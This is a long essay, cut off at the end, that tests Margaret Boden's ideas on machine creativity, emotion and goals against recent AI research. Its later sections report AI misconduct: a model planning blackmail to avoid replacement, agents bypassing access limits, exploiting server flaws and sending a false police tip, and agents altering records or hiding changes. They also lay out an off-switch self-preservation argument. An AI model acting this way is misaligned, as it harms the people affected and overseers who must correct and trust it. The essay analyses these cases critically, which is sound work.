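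In one of Boden's favourite cases, researchers at Sussex used a genetic algorithm to evolve electronic circuits that oscillate, and got a primitive radio receiver that was picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had planned a circuit that could detect radio waves, and Boden took this as evidence that a machine could acquire a fundamentally new ability. However, the researchers had set the test, and the circuit survived because it passed.

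BACON, a family of programs that Herbert Simon and his colleagues developed from the 1970s, rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and one of Kepler's laws from experimental data. Boden objected that its makers had "spoon-fed" it the relevant questions by telling it to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first. In her view, the greatest achievement of scientists such as Galileo was to ask whether mathematics describes physical events at all.

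### Tests of combination

Language models have the large store of knowledge that earlier programs lacked, so testing them can show whether a lack of knowledge was the main obstacle to combining ideas well. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models on pairs of unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress. The current version of the study includes models from 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

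The models had three tasks. For an association, the model had to connect two things through a chain of true statements. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", its subject Vincent van Gogh, and the swirls in *The Starry Night*. For an analogy, the model had to find matching chains and use them to invent something. One model matched barnacles on a whale's skin to dust mites on a mattress's cover and, because a vacuum cleaner removes the mites, invented a drone that grooms whales. For a blend, the model had to find an abstract description that fits both things and merge them into a new concept. Given Adam Smith and bacteria, one model proposed a "market colony", whose members produce order by exchanging local signals.

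Schapiro and colleagues gave the same kinds of task to 75 people recruited online, after excluding those who seemed to have used AI.

| Task | Valid answers from models | Valid answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blend | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The models had the most trouble finding an abstract description that fit both concepts in a blend. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous mass of carbohydrate whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which fits bread but not plants. When a model found a valid description, it produced a coherent blend 97% of the time.

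The comparison somewhat favors the models. The people answered only five questions of each type, and any they skipped counted as failures. Other language models marked the answers, and even when all three judges on the panel agreed, people agreed with them only 75% of the time. More importantly for Boden's argument, an association counted as useful if every link in the chain was true, and an invention counted as useful if it was coherent and feasible. Neither test considered whether anyone would want the result, and it is not obvious that anyone wants a drone that grooms whales. The results are good evidence that models now have the knowledge needed for unusual combinations, but much weaker evidence that they can pick out the valuable ones.

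The models also tended to produce similar ideas. About one invention in five shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. For example, two models asked to blend opera with documentary film produced a "testimony opera" and a "docu-opera", both with archive footage and sung testimony. Such overlap was far more common in blends (37%) than in analogies (3%). An idea that several models produce independently can still be good, but it is less surprising, and surprise is part of Boden's definition of creativity.

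### Tests of all three kinds

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, turned Boden's three kinds into procedures that a language model can follow. They describe the possible solutions to a problem as a set:

S(P, H, R) = {s : s addresses P and satisfies H and R}

*P* is the problem, *H* contains the requirements that every solution must meet, and *R* contains rules or assumptions that could change. In the combinational procedure, the model solves a distant problem, extracts the mechanism and applies it to *P*. In the exploratory procedure, it takes an existing solution and looks for neighbouring ones without changing *R*. In the transformational procedure, it first replaces *R* with new rules, then looks for solutions that the new rules allow.

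GPT-4o applied the procedures to three design problems: controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge, reducing peak electricity demand without cutting off essential use, and getting different social groups to mix more. Ten PhD students and another AI model scored the answers for novelty and usefulness. The transformational procedure did best on the bridge and electricity problems, while the combinational one had its best relative result on the social problem. In a separate test, a smaller model generated scientific hypotheses for 100 tasks. The exploratory procedure won 32.7% of its comparisons, against 25.5% for the next-best method.

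With only ten answers per method for each design problem, the rankings could easily change, so the failures are more informative. The combinational procedure often found a useful analogy but left its mechanism out of the final answer, and the transformational one changed a rule without working out all the consequences. Kekulé had to work out consequences too, because a ring of carbon atoms was useful to chemists only once they knew what else followed from it.

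The experiment does remove one of Boden's objections. A language model can describe the assumptions behind a problem and propose dropping one, which most programs could not do in 1994. But Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani told the model to look for a rule to change, and the rules belonged to small design problems, so replacing one was a much smaller change than founding Cubism.

### Poems and stories

Boden told the British Academy Review in 2018 that she didn't know of any AI programs "that can write good poetry". In an MIT Technology Review article, she called the prose of computer-written novels "horrifically bland" and said "relevance blindness" severely limited what AI could do with language.

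Many readers now disagree with her about poetry, at least when they don't know who wrote it. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed more than 1,600 people poems by famous poets such as Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, mixed with imitations by GPT-3.5. The participants correctly judged whether a poem was by a person or the model 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, other participants rated the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. But most of them seldom read poetry, and Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the imitations partly because they were easier to understand. So a fairly weak model could please casual readers, but Boden was probably thinking of more demanding ones.

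Experts were at first much less impressed by machine-written stories than other readers were. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten experts on creative writing to judge 48 short stories by 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the characters were complex and whether the ending felt earned. Stories from *The New Yorker* passed about 85% of the tests, while stories by three language models from 2023 passed between 9% and 30%.

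In 2025 Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared models with students and graduates of leading writing programmes. Each wrote a short passage in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred its passages for both their closeness to the author's style and the quality of their writing.

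This second result matters for Boden's condition that a machine must analyse styles for itself. Cohen spent decades putting his knowledge of drawing and colour into AARON, but this model extracted the patterns in the authors' prose from their books, without anyone writing rules to describe them. People still chose the authors and judged the passages, but the machine largely explored the style on its own. Whether this counts as analysis depends on the definition, since the model may not be able to explain what it learned, though many good mimics can't either.

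The passages were also short imitations of other people's writing, and a model that can produce these convincingly may still be unable to sustain a novel or develop its own voice. There is also some evidence that AI makes fiction more uniform. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but these stories were more alike than stories written without AI.

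### Ideas for research

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, use Boden's three kinds of creativity to classify methods for getting research ideas out of language models. Giving a model relevant papers to read mostly helps it recombine what they contain. Letting it generate, criticise and revise many candidates helps it explore. They conclude that transformational creativity is "still elusive". But they classify each method by how it works, so their classification shows what to expect from the method more than what it has achieved.

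In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed these alongside proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored 5.64 for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the human ones scored 4.84. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were different from one another.

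The next year the same group had 43 researchers carry out the proposals, each spending more than 100 hours on one assigned at random. Reviewers then judged the finished work. Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. This supports Boden's prediction that AI would be better at generating ideas than at evaluating them. It also shows that people find evaluation difficult, since the expert reviewers had misjudged the ideas too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the result may not hold for the models of 2026.

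### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

A machine can check its own ideas in mathematics, because a proof is either correct or it isn't. This makes mathematics a good field for machine creativity by Boden's standards, and AI's most impressive discoveries have been mathematical.

One of the earliest concerned Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangement was a type of square grid, and Erdős conjectured that no other could do much better. An OpenAI model disproved this. According to The Decoder, its arrangement gains about 1% more pairs with every doubling of the number of points. Since 2^0.014 is about 1.01, the number of pairs grows roughly as *n*^1.014, whereas Erdős expected the exponent to fall towards 1.

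The model used algebraic number theory, a subject that seems remote from points on a plane. This looks like combinational creativity, the kind Boden thought hardest for machines. The connection was not completely new, though, because Erdős's grid already relied on simpler facts about numbers. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose one that was not trained specifically for mathematics. The company chose the problem as part of a test on questions Erdős had asked, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

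On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of solutions. It had given a model about 4,000 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results for 372 of them. The model completely solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so most were general proofs. Each result took on average about three hours of the computing used for ordinary ChatGPT Pro queries. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

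#### Local smoothing

Later that month the same company announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply at certain moments. According to the conjecture, these moments are brief, so the focusing is usually much milder than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. The model's proof covers every dimension and also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

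According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, the key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and translated it the next day into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The model's work is exploratory creativity at a very high level, because it used the accepted rules of analysis to confirm something that a specialist had conjectured 35 years earlier. The new equation might eventually change how mathematicians study waves, but that depends on what they do with it, just as Kekulé's ring became transformational partly because other chemists built on it.

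#### The 3-SAT algorithm

In 3-SAT, the logic problem behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a computer has to decide whether a set of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, can all be met at once. The hypothesis was that every method must take at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases with *n* variables, for some fixed δ above zero. Hundreds of papers assumed this to show that other problems are hard.

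OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October. Anthropic's paper is *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

The algorithm follows the ordinary rules of computation, so finding it was exploration. Its effect on the field is closer to transformation, because researchers who accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis had no reason to look for whole classes of fast algorithms, and now they do. The assumption that Kekulé dropped was also a mistaken belief, about which molecules exist. If his ring was a transformation, the refutation of the hypothesis has a good claim to be one too, even if the hypothesis was only a belief about what the space of algorithms contains and not a rule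 that defines it. The main difference from Kekulé's case is that computer scientists knew the hypothesis was unproved.

#### Exotic spheres

An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December, as GeekRadar reported that month in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as if every match left a crease somewhere. Lean has checked the main result.

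John Milnor discovered the first exotic spheres, in seven dimensions, in 1956. Hardly anyone had suspected they could exist, and his discovery opened a new area of topology. By 2026 mathematicians had been asking for decades whether there were any in four dimensions, and had proposed possible examples. Milnor's discovery was therefore more transformational than the model's, even though both were of exotic spheres and the four-dimensional problem had gone unsolved for far longer. How creative a result is in Boden's third sense depends on what people already think possible, and very little on how hard it was to reach.

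#### Who chose the questions

In all three cases people had posed the question long before, so the machines were "spoon-fed" in Boden's sense, even when nobody helped them find the answer. Anthropic's account of work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how small the human part can be. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. That attempt produced a new lower bound but did not settle the hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. Although Sumner set the goal and pushed Claude to continue, Claude chose the methods and discarded the ideas that failed, which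 is the sort of evaluation Boden thought machines would find hardest.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American, says most of the prompt for another OpenAI proof was there to make the model "put in the effort". The prompt included an instruction to divide the work among as many as 64 agents. Sutherland also thinks that a reputation for difficulty discourages people from attempting a problem, so some supposedly hard problems may have easy solutions that nobody has looked for.

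We shouldn't deny that these machines are creative just because they answered other people's questions. Grigori Perelman became famous for proving a conjecture that Henri Poincaré had raised a century earlier. But Boden was right that choosing a good question is a separate achievement. A computer can check that a proof is correct, but it can't check in the same way that a theorem is worth proving. AI systems have begun to make that judgement too. Leech and colleagues report that the solved problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. The ranking presumably relies heavily on what mathematicians have written about the problems. Better evidence that machines can choose good questions would be a question that a machine posed and that mathematicians then thought worth years of their own work.

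### Are the categories good enough?

The difficulty of classifying these results supports an old criticism of Boden's scheme. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued that transformation is just exploration at a higher level, a search through possible sets of rules instead of possible results. Boden answered that exploration keeps all the initial rules, while transformation changes some of them. That is a real difference, but people can use it to classify a result only if they agree on what the rules are. If the rules of mathematics are its axioms and the laws of logic, then all the discoveries of 2026 were exploration, and so was nearly everything mathematicians have done in the last hundred years. If the rules also include a field's working assumptions, then the 3-SAT result was transformation, because it changed one of those assumptions.

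Boden admitted that there is no clear line between exploratory and transformational creativity. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that was not possible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She suggested counting small adjustments as exploration. She was not entirely consistent about the line between combinational and exploratory creativity. In 2009 she called JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles, one of the best computer models of combinational creativity, but in her essay for IAI she wrote that it was "really doing exploratory creativity", because it fills in fixed templates.

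The categories are still useful despite these borderline cases. A riddle can combine two ideas and follow a template, so a program that makes riddles can be both combinational and exploratory. The categories work better for asking what a particular program did, and which parts people did for it, than for sorting programs into separate groups. They are much less suited to a forecast such as "machines will never be transformational", because people who disagree about which rules define a field could also disagree about whether a discovery transformed it.

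Matthews (2026), an artist who works with AI, argues in *Disclosure and Dissolution* that Boden built her scheme around a human creator and a particular Western idea of individual genius. Transformation is rare and takes people a lot of effort, but in Matthews's view AI produces so much work so quickly that the category may no longer mean much. Matthews also thinks universities use Boden's terms as a "comfort blanket", because the terms let them describe AI as sophisticated search and so as not really creative.

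If universities do this, they are misreading her. Boden said that creativity is not the property of "a tiny Romantic elite", and she described biological evolution, which has no creator, as hugely creative. Her definitions don't mention effort or speed, so a machine that made a fundamental change of rule every day would be transformational each time, although people would probably find the changes less surprising after a while.

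Matthews makes a stronger point in asking whether anything can surprise the machine itself. An idea is P-creative if it is new to whoever produces it, which is hard to judge for a language model. The model has trained on a large share of everything people have written, often can't identify the source of an idea, and normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last. When it produces a striking metaphor, nobody may be able to tell whether it invented the metaphor or remembered it. The mathematical discoveries avoid this problem. There was no earlier proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension for the model to remember, so its proof was historically new and therefore, by Boden's definition, new to the model.

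## Does it matter that machines do not care?

A mathematician who spends years on a conjecture usually wants to know whether it is true. Nobody has shown that the models behind the proofs of 2026 wanted anything. Boden thought this difference was important and made two separate claims about it. The first, in her 2016 book, concerns what a truly general AI would have to be able to do. She held that it must include motivation and emotion, because a mind with many goals needs some way to choose among them. The second, from 2018, concerns whether anything matters to a machine, however able it is. She argued that computers have no needs and therefore no real goals, so they will never want to take over.

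### Emotion as a way of managing goals

On page 56 of the book, Boden treats emotions as a way of scheduling action when goals compete. She had held this view since at least 1996, when she called emotions "controlling and scheduling mechanisms" in a commentary that Luc Beaudoin reprints in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*. She thought any complex intelligence with conflicting motives would need them in a changing and unfriendly world. A few early AI researchers had built models of emotion and personality, but these were too crude to explain much. Modelling the pursuit of even one goal turned out to be hard, and most researchers dropped the subject.

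MINDER, the simulated nursemaid that Boden admired, came from Aaron Sloman's research group. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes the original design, in which the babies are robots and the nursemaid is a stationary computer outside the nursery. Simple robots called nannies carry the babies and report problems. A baby may fall into a ditch, run out of charge, become ill, or start hitting the others if an area gets too crowded. Boden's nursemaid, by contrast, has two hands and looks after the babies directly.

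The nursemaid gives every report an intensity using a simple rule, such as one that raises the intensity as a baby gets closer to a ditch. This number is a rough measure of how much attention the problem deserves, and a filter blocks any report below a certain threshold. The threshold rises when the nursemaid is busy with something urgent. If it is 3 out of 10 at a quiet moment and 7 during a rescue, a low-battery report with an intensity of 5 would get through only at the quiet moment. The filter has to be quick, because checking every report carefully would use up the time it is meant to save, so it sometimes blocks a report it should let through.

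The nursemaid then compares the remaining goals by importance, urgency, cost and opportunity. Some goals, such as catching the five o'clock train, become impossible after a deadline. Others lose value gradually, such as handing in an essay that loses five marks for each day it is late. The nursemaid must also decide how long to think about each goal, since the babies keep moving while it plans.

In an example from Beaudoin and Sloman, one area has more than three babies, and a nanny reports that a baby has a low battery. The nursemaid deals with the crowding first and orders a nanny to move a baby next door. It has just started on the battery problem when it detects that another baby is missing. The missing baby is old, and the nursemaid favours older babies, so the goal of finding it interrupts the planning. The nursemaid asks every nanny for a report, sets a reminder to start a search,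 and returns to the battery problem. Bringing the baby to the recharging point would make that area too full, so another baby has to leave. Meanwhile, the nursemaid overlooks another baby with a low battery.

Wright and Sloman (1997) reported that their working program, MINDER1, could enter a state they called perturbance, in which insistent concerns keep breaking in and disrupt the program's control of its own attention. The state emerged from the way the program's components interacted, without a separate component for "anxiety". Grief has a similar structure, because a bereaved person trying to work cannot stop thoughts of the dead from coming back. Boden did not deny that emotions involve conscious sensations, but she considered this effect on thought and action at least as important. Wright and Sloman were more cautious, calling their program only "protoemotional".

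Boden's claim is convincing if "emotion" means whatever sets priorities among competing goals. A faster computer could consider more goals at once and might need a less severe filter, but it would still need priorities because it could not send one nursemaid to two places at once. It is less clear that the mechanism has to resemble human emotion. Every computer's operating system already lets urgent signals interrupt less urgent work, and nobody considers that an emotion. The nursemaid's task is harder because priorities depend on a situation that keeps changing, but this seems to be a difference of degree.

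The makers of large language models did not build anything like MINDER into them, but training may have produced something with a similar effect. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made the model more likely to cheat or attempt blackmail. In one test, the model was handling email for a fictional company when it learned that it would soon be replaced and that the chief technology officer was having an affair. It planned to use the affair as leverage.

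Part of what Boden meant by an emotion is an internal state that responds to pressure and changes what the system does. But she also thought that emotions help a mind manage its goals sensibly, and this pattern led the model to make worse choices. Anxiety often does the same to people, so the finding doesn't count against her account. It does suggest that a machine can acquire some of the functions of emotion from training, even if its builders lack the theory of emotion that Boden thought they would need.

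### From needs to goals

Boden set out her other argument in a Cambridge lecture in June 2018, which *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* summarises, and in an essay adapted from it for the magazine Aeon, *Robot says: Whatever*. It has five steps:

1. Living things have needs, which they must satisfy to survive and do well.
2. Things matter to us because of our needs, so needs are the basis of caring.
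3. We adopt particular goals only in relation to our needs.
4. Computers are artefacts, and artefacts cannot have needs.
5. Therefore nothing matters to a computer, and it has no real goals.

Boden took her account of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 arranged human needs in five levels. From lowest to highest, they are biological needs such as food and sleep; safety; love and belonging; esteem, which includes self-respect and the respect of others; and "self-actualisation", or personal growth and fulfilment. She wrote that a person can survive unhappily if only the two lowest levels are met, but needs love and esteem to thrive and self-actualisation to flourish.

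People share these needs but pursue very different goals because of them. Boden imagined a man queuing for a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to impress a guest with cucumber sandwiches, test the bread for poison, or paint it. Someone who knows only that he wants the bread does not know what he cares about, or whether he would be content with a white loaf. Boden argued that a computer's goals, by contrast, can always be explained by some person's goals. AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat Lee Sedol, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated when he lost to Deep Blue.

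Boden concluded that robots "certainly won't want to" take over, because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling" (both quoted by Rosenwald). She also concluded that people and AI systems could not truly collaborate. A job provides company and respect as well as money, and she expected that working alongside machines would not contribute to people's wellbeing in the same way.

The point about work is plausible and does not depend on how capable the machines are. A programmer who supervises twenty AI agents may get a lot done without a single colleague whose good opinion is worth earning. Boden made a related claim about care, citing research in which an hour a week of personal attention eased the distress of lonely people in care, and said that computers could not provide such attention. Taylor (2018), in *AI: lack of goals is a symptom of the problem*, a blog post about the Aeon essay,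 replied that people need only to feel loved and respected, so a convincing machine should do just as well. Researchers could test whether it does. But if the benefit lasts only while a person mistakenly believes that the machine cares, Boden's worry about dignity still applies.

### Can only living things have needs?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that artefacts cannot have needs. Maslow's list cannot support this claim, because it describes human beings. A machine that doesn't need company or respect might still have other needs, just as an oak tree needs neither but still needs water. Boden's reason was that needs are intrinsic to systems that exist autonomously, which she took to mean living organisms.

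Taylor asked what justifies this, and what is so special about living matter. Boden had accused the computer scientist Steve Omohundro of begging the question by assuming that AI systems could care about their own survival. Taylor thought Boden did the same by assuming that they could not. If "need" means something only an organism can have, then computers lack needs by definition, but we can't use that definition to predict how a future machine will behave.

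A better defence of Boden's distinction compares what happens to robots and animals when they run out of energy. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but it needs the charge only to do what its owner wants. If the battery goes flat, the owner can recharge it a year later and the robot will be unharmed. An animal that stops eating soon dies, and its body decays. This difference is real and fits the strict sense of metabolism that Boden had used to define life. However, engineers could narrow it by building a robot that must keep finding energy and repairing itself to go on existing. Boden would then have to accept that the robot had needs or explain why its survival still did not count.

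A goal also may not have to originate in the one who pursues it. One of Taylor's readers pointed out that no human chose to feel hunger. Evolution explains why we want food, and our parents and culture explain many of our other goals, but those goals are still ours. So even if every machine goal could be traced to a person, that alone would not show that the goals were unreal.

A stronger case comes from biological accounts of feeling. The brain constantly predicts and adjusts heart rate, blood chemistry and other bodily states, and in *Being You* (2021) Anil Seth says he thinks emotions are fundamentally how this regulation feels from the inside. A language model has no such body to regulate. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig disagreed with Boden's claim that machines could never have feelings. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*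 quotes him as saying that a complex non-human system might develop "a meaningful version of subjectivity", though he did not know how anyone could verify it. The question remains unsettled, but like Seth's doubts about conscious machines, it concerns what machines can feel rather than what they can do.

Boden's own views require this distinction. If AGI requires emotion, emotion requires needs, and only living things have needs, then no computer could ever have AGI. Yet Boden held that AGI is possible in principle. Her views are consistent only if the emotion that AGI requires is the kind MINDER was a first attempt at, a way of controlling thought and action, rather than the kind that depends on being alive. So lacking needs in her sense does not prevent a machine from being generally intelligent.

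### Harm without motives

A system can do damage while pursuing a goal it does not care about. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players. Nobody thinks the program enjoyed this. It had learned to increase a score that did not measure what the researchers wanted.

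Boden acknowledged this sort of problem two years before the lecture. On page 159 of her book, she granted that machines may find solutions "which don't suit us", and she cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell on variables that people leave out of an objective. Suppose a factory can make one more item a day for every thousand litres of waste it releases into a river. If a program's objective counts only the items, the best plan is to release as much waste as the pipes will carry, even though the gain is tiny. The objective gives no value to the survival of the fish, so the program can choose this plan without being hostile to them.

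Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an advanced system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed. Boden replied that Omohundro assumed machines could be motivated as we are, but the argument doesn't need this assumption. A robot that chooses whichever plan gives it the best chance of fetching a cup of coffee might succeed 90% of the time if it stays on. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first, its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90%, so the robot would disable it even though it has no fear of death.

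The argument does require that the robot can work out that disabling the switch is an option, that only the coffee counts in its decision, and that tampering with the switch is safe enough. If tampering had a 15% chance of breaking the robot, the chance of success would fall to 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, and the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. Omohundro and Bostrom identified a real danger for systems that plan far ahead and pursue a single measure of success, but they did not show that every capable machine will be like that.

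In the journal *Artificial Life*, Inman Harvey (2024) defends a view close to Boden's. He distinguishes AI inspired by computation from AI inspired by cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and credits cybernetics with making deep learning possible. But he thinks researchers have nearly always framed AI's task in the computational way, as making tools for people to use. He argues that such tools have no motivations of their own ("the robots could not care less"), so any risk of robots "taking over" is entirely the fault of their human users.

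Harvey's conclusion concerns blame more than safety. When a badly built dam bursts, we blame the engineers and not the concrete, but that does not make the people downstream any safer. His argument also describes only what researchers have made so far, and leaves open whether they could build a machine with motivations of its own if they set out to make something other than a tool.

### What AI models did in 2026

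Until recently, most of the evidence about machines pursuing goals in harmful ways came from games and thought experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should not have sent. It also bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its web-reading tool. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

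Most of these cases fit Russell's point fairly well. Claude met an obstacle during a task and treated it as part of the problem to solve when it should have stopped. We can explain this without assuming that Claude wanted the data for itself.

Anthropic considered two earlier groups of incidents much more serious. They happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told to carry out an attack as an exercise. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and ran the model again. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. However, the models did not abandon the exercises for another aim, hide what they had done or try to coordinate with other agents, and some tried to stop. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a model can cause harm by persisting with a task,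 but they do not show the general drive for resources and self-protection that Omohundro predicted.

Other experiments are harder to reconcile with Boden's claim that a computer's goals always come from people. Anthropic has published case studies in which a model pursued "its own motivation against a user's instructions", for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. In some, an agent altered records or hid a change to a program. People made the training data and chose the rewards, so in a sense the behaviour still came from them, but no user or developer had asked for it. These were test cases, which are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it does it, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing the blackmail seen in its earlier tests. Still, Boden's claim holds only if "explained by human goals" covers results that no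 human intended, and it then offers little reassurance.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

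If machines were safe because they have no needs, the danger should stay low no matter how capable they became. But the reason Jurkovic and colleagues gave for safety will weaken as the models improve.

None of this behaviour shows that Claude cares about anything. A system that feels nothing could work around a restriction in the same way. A model that writes about wanting to finish a job has learned from writing by people who did want things. Even the "desperation" pattern is evidence about what drives the model's choices, not about whether it feels desperate.

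### The danger in not caring

Boden's argument removes some reasons for fear. A machine without needs will not seek power out of resentment, ambition or boredom, as machines do in films. A language model might still imitate those motives, because it was trained on so many stories about them, and a model that controls a company's email could do as much harm by imitating them as by having them.

But a machine that doesn't care also lacks a restraint that most people have. Most people who are determined to finish a job will stop if they see that they are hurting someone, because that person matters to them too. Boden opened her Aeon essay by comparing AI systems to John Marcher, the hero of Henry James's *The Beast in the Jungle*, who discovers too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the woman who devoted her life to him. Marcher's indifference harmed her even though he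 never wanted to hurt her.

A machine that does not care about people can still act with consideration if its training has made it reliably give weight to their interests. Whether it does depends on how developers train and test it, and they have to find out by observing its behaviour. Boden had a stronger argument when she said that decisions about things that matter require human judgement, because the people affected have to live with the result.

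## Do test results show general intelligence?

Boden's argument about needs leaves open how capable a machine could become. She judged general ability by the standard AI's founders had set, in which vision, language, learning, creativity and motor control all work together on many sorts of problem. "We're nowhere near that", she told Oxford University Press in 2016.

She never turned this into a test with a pass mark, so people can argue about how well a machine would have to see or move. But the list is specific enough to compare with the machines of 2026. It includes control of a body, which most later definitions leave out, but not emotion, which she required in her book.

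### What counts as AGI

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V is the reward agent π can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. No procedure can calculate K in every case, so nobody can use the formula to give a real machine an exact score.

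In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this precise enough for people to apply, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in over a century of human test results. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, weighted each at 10%, and adapted tests designed for people.

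| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story and continuing to follow a user's corrections. A machine with this gap could still score 90% by getting full marks for everything else, but a person with the same profile would forget each day's training and could hardly keep a job. If researchers multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. So its score of 57% does not mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI.

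*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, finds another ambiguity. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether it is enough for a machine to perform well when asked. Their method also measures breadth by the number of domains covered and does not require a machine to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also leave out specialised knowledge with economic value, which OpenAI's definition depends on. A machine could therefore score 100% without being able to replace an accountant, or replace thousands of accountants and still score below 100% because its memory is poor.

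### The claim that AGI has arrived

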